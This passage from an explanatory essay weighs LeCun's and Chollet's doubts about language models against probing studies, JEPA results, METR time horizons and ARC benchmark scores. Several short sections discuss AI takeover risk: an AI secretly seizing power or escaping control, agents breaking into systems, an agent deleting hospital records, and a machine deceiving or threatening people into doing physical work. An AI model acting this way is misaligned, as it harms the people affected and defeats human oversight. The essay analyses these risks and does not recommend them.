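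Children born blind are a difficult case for LeCun's calculation. They receive almost none of the visual data it counts, yet they learn that cups fall and that things on a moving table move. This suggests that the amount of visual data is not the most important factor. Their development is still compatible with his broader view that intelligence needs experience of the world, because they can explore it with their hands, ears and bodies.

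The argument applies only to models that learn from text. Several leading models now also take in images, and LeCun needs a different argument against those. He thinks most developers use visual data in the wrong way.

### A game board inside the network

Researchers can look for a world model directly by examining the inside of a network. In 2022, Kenneth Li of Harvard and his colleagues did this with Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million random games, each written as a list of moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to suggest legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01 percent.

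Li and his colleagues then trained a probe, a second small network that used the first one's internal activity to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. It was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent when they did this with an untrained network.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal activity as if one disc had flipped. The network then suggested moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no legal game could produce that board. Its suggestions contained almost three errors per altered board without the intervention and about 0.1 with it. This is strong evidence that the network used a representation of the board to choose its moves.

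Later studies found similar structure with simpler tools. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg showed that a linear probe, which only computes weighted sums, can read the Othello board if the pieces are labeled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who had argued against LeCun in the Munk Debate, used linear probes on Llama 2, a language model trained on ordinary text. When the model processed a city's name, the probes could estimate the city's latitude and longitude.

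*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to maps that a model has to build while reading. The model reads step-by-step descriptions of random walks through a network of fruits, then does a navigation task that requires it to combine two steps. A linear probe can recover the network's arrangement from the model's internal activity. A few worked examples help the model use this map, so a model can apparently contain a map without making much use of it.

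Part of the disagreement with LeCun is about what "world model" means. The fruit study counts a fixed map as a world model but acknowledges that this is narrower than a model of change over time or of cause and effect. LeCun means the latter kind, and a map of cities does not qualify. The Othello network comes much closer, because every move changes the board and the network keeps track of the result. But its world has only 64 squares, and the rules fully determine what each move does.

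### Correct directions through impossible streets

The best evidence for LeCun comes from networks that predict very well but represent the world strangely. In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The networks proposed legal turns almost every time, and the researchers could usually identify which intersection the taxi had reached by using a probe. By the standards of the Othello experiments, the networks seemed to have learned the map.

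Vafa and his colleagues devised stricter tests. They checked whether the networks allowed the same next turns after any two routes to the same intersection, and whether they distinguished between routes that ended at different intersections. The networks often failed both tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the networks' directions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets.

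These errors hardly mattered on an ordinary trip. But when the researchers forced a network trained on efficient routes to take an unplanned turn 1 percent of the time, its success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about two-thirds, whereas a driver who knew the streets would have found another way.

In 2025, Vafa and another group of colleagues tried something similar with gravity. They trained a network on simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law makes that force proportional to

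m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that had already learned the law from the orbits should have needed little help to find the force. Instead, its answers were poor. When the researchers looked for the formula that best described them, they got meaningless expressions that changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. They also gave orbits and some of the forces to OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of them inferred anything like Newton's law from the examples, although each could have recited it on request.

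These results show that accurate prediction does not guarantee a coherent model of the world, but not that prediction can never produce one. In the taxi study, a network trained on random drives coped with detours much better than the networks trained on efficient routes. Vafa's group also tested Othello networks and found that one trained on random games had a coherent model of the board, while one trained on championship games did not. Random play leads to unusual positions that skilled play mostly avoids. The difference seems to come from how widely the training data covers the possible situations, and narrow coverage would be just as much of a problem for a system that learned from video.

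The gravity result also sets a high standard. Kepler had a model of the solar system that predicted the motions of the planets decades before Newton explained them, but he lacked a law that also described how a cannonball falls. Today's language models probably contain a mixture of good models, partial models and rules of thumb, and it is hard to know in advance which they will use to answer a new question.

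### How a JEPA learns

LeCun's alternative begins with a difference between words and video. To fill in the blank in "the cat is chasing the blank in the kitchen," a network can score every word in the dictionary, and "mouse" will score high. It can't list every possible next second of a video, because the cat could turn its head in countless ways, each with different light on every hair. LeCun told Fridman in 2022 that researchers had "no idea how to do this properly." A network that has to predict every pixel wastes most of its resources on details that nobody could predict.

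A JEPA avoids this by predicting a summary. Suppose that x is a video of a hand pushing a table with a glass on it, and y is what happens next. An encoder turns x into a list of numbers, and an encoder also turns y into one. A predictor then receives the numbers for x, along with the action a (the push) and a variable z that stands for whatever x leaves uncertain. It tries to produce the numbers for y. Training adjusts the networks to reduce

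‖Pred(Enc(x), a, z) − Enc(y)‖² + a penalty for throwing away information

Without the penalty, the encoder could give every video the same list of numbers. The prediction would then always be perfect, but the system would have learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy in LeCun's 2024 slides requires each number to vary across videos and keeps different numbers from carrying the same information. Another trains one encoder to match a slowly changing copy of itself. This works well, although LeCun writes that "we don't completely understand why." The training also limits how much information z can hold, since otherwise z could contain the answer.

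The most direct evidence that this can produce a usable world model came from Meta in June 2025, while LeCun was still there. Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the network predict the representations of those parts. They then used less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings to train a predictor of the effects of actions. The resulting system controlled robot arms in two laboratories where none of the recordings had been made. It planned each movement by searching for actions whose predicted result matched a picture of the goal.

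The arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 percent of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65 percent. A system trained to imitate human operators succeeded in 15 percent of attempts with the cup and 10 percent with the box. Planning each action took about 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a rival world model that generated video. These results are impressive for so little robot data and support LeCun's view that a machine can learn a lot of physics by watching.

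V-JEPA 2 is still far from being able to clear a dinner table. The researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps, and the system's performance depended on where they put the camera. Along with V-JEPA 2, Meta released a test of intuitive physics in which a system has to tell possible events from impossible ones. People found it easy, but the best video models, including V-JEPA 2, scored close to chance. Vafa's question about coherence therefore applies to JEPAs too.

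The two approaches also overlap more than LeCun's rhetoric suggests. *ER-JEPA* (2026) describes VL-JEPA, which predicts the representation of a text from an image and a question, and LLM-JEPA, which adds a JEPA objective to ordinary next-word training. If JEPAs supply something that language models lack, developers will not have to give up language models to get it.

### The text study of October 2026

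LeCun has since applied the idea to text. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) studied how closely networks trained only on text resemble networks trained only on images. Other researchers had noticed that the resemblance grows as language models get larger. Balestriero and LeCun argue that it depends mainly on which pieces of data a network learns to treat as related.

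Two people might describe the same photograph as "a dog runs on the beach" and "a puppy plays by the sea." The captions share a scene but not their wording, so a network that learns to give them similar representations has to pick up the scene. Balestriero and LeCun call such a pair good views. A language model instead learns to connect the beginning of a passage with its continuation. They call these bad views, because the two parts share a writer's style as well as a subject, and the network uses some of its capacity on style. They proved that JEPAs trained separately on images and text with good views learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, under idealized conditions that none of their experiments meets exactly.

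To measure the resemblance, they took 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network treated as most similar. They then did the same for the captions with a text network and counted how many items appeared on both lists. Random lists would overlap by about 1 percent.

| Text network | Parameters | Agreement with the vision network |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA trained on good views | 109 million | 18.4% |
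| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 15.4% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 15.1% |
| Next-word model, same texts as the JEPA | 109 million | 11.1% |
| JEPA trained on bad views, same texts | 109 million | 8.8% |

The good-view JEPA needed 21.6 million training samples to perform about as well as the next-word model did with 900 million. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun gave a next-word model two captions of each picture together, which raised its agreement only from 4.2 to 4.3 percent. The advantage therefore comes mostly from how the JEPA learns, not just from the information about which captions belong together.

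The comparison with the much larger language models is less fair because the JEPA gained visual knowledge through captions. For each web image, it learned from three texts, two of them written by an AI captioner that could see the picture. When Balestriero and LeCun used only the original text and a paraphrase, agreement in a smaller model fell from 10.7 to 6.0 percent. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 also date from 2024, so the study provides little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

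Even the best-scoring model shared fewer than two of its ten neighbors with the vision network, and listing similar pictures is different from predicting what happens when someone pushes a table. The theory does not cover JEPAs that predict the effects of actions, the kind LeCun wants for planning.

LeCun's complaint has changed. In 2022, he said that some basic knowledge of the physical world was not present in any text. In 2026, he and Balestriero called next-word prediction "a remarkably inefficient route" to a representation that text and images share. An inefficient method can still succeed if enough money is spent on it. In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun called the belief that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS," but he also said that investors had put hundreds of billions of dollars into it.

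### What AMI Labs is building

LeCun now has a company to test his view. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in November 2025 that he was leaving after 12 years. He is executive chairman of his new company, AMI (advanced machine intelligence) Labs. It reportedly raised $1 billion in its first round of funding, though Brown University put the sum at more than $1 billion.

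AMI Labs is building world models that learn from images, video, audio, scientific measurements and other noisy data that developers of language models tend to neglect. It aims to use the objective-driven design to build a system that can predict the results of its actions and plan with those predictions. LeCun therefore has a financial interest in the claim that language models are a dead end, though he was making that claim years before he founded the company.

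At Brown, he said that within five years, "at the very best," researchers might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, without having reached it. He added that AI had always turned out to be harder than people thought. That is true of robots that clear tables but less true of writing software, where AI improved faster than he expected.

### What a missing world model would mean for risk

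If LeCun is right about language models, they cannot satisfy the capability premise in Carlsmith's argument, because a machine that cannot predict what its actions will do cannot plan to take power. But this would only delay the danger until somebody builds a machine with a good world model, which LeCun has raised a billion dollars to do. In his Harvard slides, he wrote that machines will eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains, and that people should "welcome that not fear it."

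If AMI Labs succeeds, LeCun will have to rely entirely on his other arguments, especially the one about guardrails. People who take comfort from his low opinion of chatbots are relying on a limitation that he is trying to remove. A rival could also copy the world model without the guardrails, because a JEPA can be built without a penalty for harming people. A developer could attach a JEPA to the kind of language-model agent that LeCun considers unsafe.

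A machine may not need to understand much physics to do harm. LeCun told Fridman that learning the basic physics of the world was problem number one. He ranked whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals, which many people take to be language and logical reasoning, "number 634." Developers have not followed that order. They built systems that argue and write software long before building one that can reliably empty a dishwasher. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so with less understanding of falling objects than a house cat has.

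An agent that attacks computers works in a world of files, passwords and network connections, and nearly all of it can be described in text. When the agent runs a command, it can read the result in the computer's output, so it can learn the effects of its actions without a camera. It can also learn by trial and error more safely than a car can. LeCun's learner without a world model has to drive off the cliff thousands of times, which rules out that method for cars, but an agent can crash a copy of a program thousands of times in an afternoon. The same is partly true of fraud and persuasion, which require a good model of people, because people have written a great deal about themselves.

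Physical ignorance protects humanity better against a takeover that lasts. To do without people, a machine would have to keep power stations running, replace broken chips and repair its repair robots. Until machines can do this, they will depend on human workers, who could refuse to cooperate or switch things off. This dependence is a safeguard against some forms of extinction, but it does less to prevent a permanent loss of control, since a machine could pay, deceive or threaten people into doing the physical work, as human rulers do.

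The taxi experiment also offers some reassurance. An AI trying to escape human control would have to keep changing its plan as people noticed and responded, and one with an incoherent world model might fail at the first unexpected obstacle. But even an agent that failed to take over could cause a disaster while pursuing an ordinary goal, for example if it had a faulty model of a hospital's computers.

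## The compounding-error argument against language models

LeCun has another argument about the limits of language models, based on how they produce text rather than on what text can teach them. They write one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In 2023 LeCun argued that every token carries some risk of a mistake that ruins the answer, so a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong. If so, a language model could not carry out a plan with thousands of steps, such as designing a bridge or taking power.

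Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk, independently of the others, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.01, a 100-token answer has a 0.37 chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words, the chance is about one in 23,000.

LeCun accepted that better training would make e smaller, but he thought nothing could eliminate it as long as models wrote one token at a time. Miranda (2026) calculates in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that cutting e from 1 percent to 0.1 percent only raises the length at which half of all answers fail from about 70 tokens to about 700. In his Harvard slides of March 2024, LeCun called such models "doomed" and the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)." He told a New York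 University seminar in September 2025 that they were still doomed, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether errors behave as the formula requires. They probably don't occur at a constant rate, because many tokens in a proof or a program are almost fully determined by the preceding text, such as the bracket that closes an expression. If only 10 of 1,000 tokens carry a 1 percent risk of error and the rest are safe, the chance of a correct answer is 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.

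The assumption that errors are independent matters just as much. If a model gets every token wrong in one answer out of a hundred and makes no mistakes in the others, its average error rate is 1 percent per token, yet 99 percent of its answers are correct at any length. Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption when he spoke to Fridman in 2024. Fridman asked him in that conversation whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

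That question concerns the assumption that does most of the work, which is that mistakes are permanent. Suppose the model notices and repairs 99 percent of its errors. The effective error rate falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct answer over 1,000 tokens becomes

(1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The model slips as often as before, but it now succeeds nine times in ten instead of once in 23,000.

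LeCun could reply that repair only postpones the failure, since at 10,000 tokens the chance is back to 0.37. He would be right if the model had a single opportunity to catch each mistake. But a programmer who overlooks a bug on Monday may find it on Thursday, when a test fails. Miranda suggests a model with two states, on track and off track, in which a system that has gone wrong has some probability r of recovering at each step. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at

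r / (e + r)

With e at 0.01 and r at 0.1, this is about 0.91 after either a thousand or a million steps. If r is zero, the system eventually goes off track and stays there, as LeCun predicted. Miranda proposed fitting both models to real systems but reported no results.

LeCun could also say that an answer never left the correct set if the model could later fix it. Mistakes would then be permanent by definition, but e would count only the mistakes the model couldn't fix, and there would be little reason to think e was near 1 percent.

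### Learning to go back

LeCun's remedy was to build fluent models that do not write one token at a time. Compounding errors also resemble a known weakness of imitation learning, which has a different remedy. A self-driving car trained only on recordings of good driving has no examples of returning to its lane, so a small drift takes it into situations even less like its training data. Such a system needs examples of how to correct a mistake. Published text contains fairly few such examples because writers usually delete their mistakes.

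Reasoning models produce their own training examples. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Developers give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation with a known result or a piece of code with tests. The model writes a long chain of reasoning and then an answer, often many times for the same problem. Reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. An attempt that contains a mistake can still receive the full reward if the model notices and corrects it, but usually receives nothing if the mistake carries through to the end. Over many problems, the model learns to check its work and abandon approaches that fail.

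In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained one version of its model by reinforcement learning without first giving it worked examples of reasoning. During training, the model's score on a mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6 to 71 percent, and the model began to reconsider earlier steps in its reasoning.

Developers of reasoning models weakened the premise of LeCun's argument even though the models still write one token at a time, the feature he blamed. They did this with reinforcement learning. LeCun's Harvard slides recommended that researchers "abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favor of planning with a world model, and keep it only for adjusting the system when a plan turns out badly.

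LeCun repeated a related complaint in July 2025, in a conversation transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). A language model uses a fixed amount of computation on each token, so if it has to answer yes or no, it cannot use more on a harder question. A reasoning model largely avoids this limit by writing thousands of tokens before it answers. LeCun thinks people mostly reason without writing down the steps, though he allowed that they do write them down in mathematics, "which is a special case, or perhaps coding."

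### How long a task models can finish

METR's measurements are the best-known evidence on whether models fail as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is

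P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty by how long a task takes a person, and the model usually works several times faster.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours that November, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the technology publication The Information, reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon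 was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. In METR's original data, the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was about seven months.

The individual horizons are imprecise. Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which was so wide because METR had too few sufficiently hard tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the others. METR added longer tasks in November, with the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), but most of the human times are still estimates. METR (2026) also found that reasonable alternatives to its choice of curve lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The trend in horizons is more reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that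 errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis.

METR's data also provide a direct test of LeCun's formula. If random slips at a constant rate caused the failures, GPT-5 would have had a roughly even chance on every task near its horizon, and six attempts at such a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3 percent of the time. But of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third and failed on every attempt at another third, so it seems to have failed mainly because some tasks were beyond its ability.

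Length is also a poor guide to difficulty for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the time, the longer tasks give an AI about fifteen times as many chances to make a mistake. Difficulty rises steadily for tasks longer than 30 minutes, perhaps because longer tasks tend to contain harder problems.

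### Two proofs and a checker

Compounding errors should do the most damage in mathematics, where one false step can invalidate a proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), the main result also has a Lean proof.

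A proof checker like Lean can keep errors from compounding. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps, and a model gets each step right half the time. Without a checker, its chance of getting the whole proof right on the first attempt is 0.5¹⁰⁰, which is less than one in a billion billion billion. If Lean rejects each wrong step immediately and the model tries that step again, the model needs about 200 tries in total to complete all 100 steps. The number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the proof, whereas without a checker, the chance of success shrinks exponentially. Real proofs are harder, because a step can be valid and still not help complete the proof.

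So the checker deserves part of the credit, though perhaps not most of it for the local smoothing proof. OpenAI's models found that proof on October 18, and the Lean version followed a day later. Since it took only a day to formalize, the proof was probably right, or very nearly right, before the computer checked it.

LeCun's view of AI's ability in mathematics has changed. His 2024 slides listed help with writing code as a strength of language models, and mathematics, reasoning and planning as things they are not good at. By October 2026, when he described the limits of current AI to 박 in Seoul, he was making an exception for mathematics and software development. His remark about thinking on paper explains why he might make that exception, but the compounding formula does not, because it doesn't take subject matter into account. If the number of tokens were the obstacle, long proofs and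 large programs should have been among the last things language models could produce.

How easily results can be checked explains the pattern better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can verify the answers, but that it is harder to apply where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who considered none of them useful.

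### Where errors still add up

Language models are still less reliable on longer tasks in real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports estimates of the shares the agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
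|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Under LeCun's formula, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so a success rate of 46 percent should have fallen to about 21 percent, but it fell to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the improvement may not all come from better models. The kind of task mattered at least as much as its length. Between August and October, the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

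Agents look less capable when they must be more reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' internal data to estimate the length of real task that agents finish 80 percent of the time. Faisal reports Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. These are Naam's own calculations, and estimates at a high threshold are sensitive to tasks that are unclear or impossible for reasons unrelated to length. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also found a gap in a test by the research group Epoch AI, where none of six models given tasks from Epoch's own work met the standard it expects of an employee.

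LeCun's arithmetic applies best to work made of many separate pieces that nobody checks. METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because people could split them up and solve them in parallel. Yet a payroll system with an independent 1 percent chance of making an error for each of 1,000 employees has the same one in 23,000 chance of paying everybody correctly.

A secret attempt to take power would also at least partly fit the formula. Once people discover the plan, the AI cannot undo the discovery, and it cannot check in advance how a government will react, as it could check a proof. This gives some reassurance about present models, but less about cyberattacks, where an agent can often try a command, see that it failed and try another.

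The same arithmetic makes it harder to keep agents safe. If an agent has an independent one in 1,000 chance of doing something forbidden each time it acts, the probability that it will do so at least once in 1,000 actions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The agent may notice its mistake afterward, but if it has deleted a hospital's records, they can't be restored without a backup.

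## Chollet's ARC tests and his revised expectations

François Chollet, the creator of the Keras programming library, thought language models could apply what they had stored in training but could not work out anything new. In 2019, three years before ChatGPT, he published a set of puzzles to measure that ability in any AI system, so researchers have been able to check his doubts against scores. In 2017, he had also argued that AI will never improve itself explosively.

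### The 2017 essay

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, Chollet argued that the hard takeoff Yudkowsky feared, in which AI rapidly designs ever better AI, cannot happen. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation, because a brain is only one part of a system that includes a body, an upbringing, tools and a culture. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days, and he noted that a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago had little to work with. Improving only the brain would do little, he argued, just as speeding up a factory's conveyor belt does little if everything else stays the same.

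He also argued that self-improvement meets growing friction. Success helps empires and investments grow further too, he said, but eventually some other part of the system holds them back. Science was his main example. He thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half century before. In an interview excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, he dismissed the rising number of published papers as merely a measure of the resources science consumes.

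The weakest part of the essay is its appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Chollet inferred that general intelligence does not exist. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called this "not a promising sign," though he found some valuable criticism elsewhere in the essay. Most of the problems the theorem averages over have no pattern at all, and the real world has many. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, a rule due to Laplace puts the chance of heads on the next toss at

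(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

A rule that always predicts a 73 percent chance of heads is perfect for a coin with exactly that bias. Laplace's rule soon does almost as well on that coin and also learns the bias of any other, so it is more general in every practical sense.

Yudkowsky's best example against the argument from situation was AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. Human players learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed them in three days without either. Go is an unusually favorable case because a computer can play millions of games against itself, whereas a new drug has to be tested on patients.

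The friction argument is harder to dismiss, and a standard formula from computer engineering shows what it depends on. If thinking takes up a share p of the time needed for AI research, and thinking becomes k times faster while everything else stays the same, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Yudkowsky suggested that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress 50 times faster. That would require thinking to take up about 98 percent of research time. If it took up half, progress would be just under twice as fast. Chollet wrote that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI, which implies that thinking's share was near zero, but neither he nor Yudkowsky had measured it.

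Even with this friction, research could speed up a lot. If p is 90 percent, research speeds up almost tenfold, and engineers would have to absorb almost a decade of progress every year. Chollet's view of science can also be used to argue for a speed-up. If science has kept a steady pace only because the number of scientists kept growing, the automated researchers Bengio described would be a way to add scientists much faster.

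### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In a much simplified form, for tasks that the system masters,

intelligence ≈ average of [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system knew at the start, experience is the practice it has had, and generalization difficulty is how far the test departs from that practice. If one chess player reaches a certain level after 500 games and another reaches it after 50 million, they have the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay written as a dialogue, accepts that learning this efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

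A fair test therefore has to control for what the test-taker already knows. Chollet's ARC (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus) puzzles require prior knowledge only of basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In this made-up example, the letters stand for red, blue, green and yellow squares.

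| Example 1, before | Example 1, after | Example 2, before | Example 2, after | Test, before | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R · · | · · · | G · · | · · · | · R · | · · · |
| · · B | · · · | · · · | G · · | B · · | · R · |
| · · · | R · B | G · Y | G · Y | · R · | B R · |

The squares fall until they land on something. Example 1 also fits the rule "move every square to the bottom row," but example 2 rules that out because one green square lands on top of another.

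Memorizing this puzzle helps little, because the next one might require finding the largest shape or the missing part of a pattern. Chollet kept some puzzles private so that nobody could train on them. But programs that simply tried huge numbers of combinations of grid operations could solve up to half of the first version. Large language models did much worse for years. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024.

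### What o3 did, and what it cost

In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored 75.7 percent on the private puzzles with six attempts at each. With 1,024 attempts it scored 87.5 percent. Chollet announced the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). (ARC Prize is the foundation he helped start to run the tests.)

The higher score took about 172 times as much computing, and its cost was hard to establish. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated* reported that the estimate rose from around $3,000 per puzzle to possibly $30,000. ARC Prize has since repriced the higher-scoring version at $4,560 per puzzle and the six-attempt version at $26. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. These costs made o3 impractical, but they do not show that it was unintelligent by Chollet's definition,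 which takes into account knowledge and practice. His 2019 paper treats efficiency in computing, time and energy separately.

The more serious issue was that OpenAI had trained this o3 on 75 percent of the public training puzzles. The headline scores came from different puzzles, so o3 could not simply recall the answers. Even so, by Chollet's standard, a given score is less impressive after practice on the same kind of puzzle, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that practice. The o3 that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025 was a different model, as ARC Prize confirmed, so testing it could not show how much the practice had helped either.

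### Two harder tests

Chollet expected o3 to score below 30 percent on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, where he thought a smart person would exceed 95 percent without training. The test was released in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition solved 24 percent of the private puzzles, at 20 cents each, according to ARC Prize. The consulting firm IntuitionLabs reported that scores then rose quickly. A system from Poetiq reached 54 percent in December 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 later reached between 69 and 75 percent.

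On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed 85 percent on the private set. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 percent. EconoTimes reported in *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) that Chen's system ran offline and that the score earned him the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize.

The third version replaced the puzzles with games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, explain that the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and a set of legal actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The player has to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions the player takes on each level with the number taken by people playing for the first time, so a system that wins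 with many wasted actions scores poorly.

| Test | Launched | Early score | Score at or near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 87.5% (o3 preview, December 2024) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (competition winner, 2025) | 91.25% (Chen, December 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.51% (best model at launch) | 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) or 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), December 2026 |

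GPT-6.2 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores come from different test setups. It scored 70.3 percent in the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 100 percent when it could keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The setup had mattered even more in July, when the best verified score was 7.78 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that the company's model scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and compress long histories.

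Chollet accepted part of OpenAI's complaint. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out software built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. That seems fair, since nobody would test a person's reasoning by erasing their thoughts after every move. A test with the wrong settings can make a model look much weaker than it is, which should worry anyone who relies on a model's weakness for safety, as METR did when it judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low.

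By September, the comparison with people had changed too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. This is awkward for LeCun's view as well as Chollet's earlier one, because the model built a working description of an unfamiliar world, including the effects of its own actions, while playing.

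### How Chollet changed his mind

When Chollet complained in 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress toward general AI, he regarded language models as stores of small programs. He thought a prompt retrieved one of these programs and the model ran it, so a model could have any amount of skill without being able to adapt.

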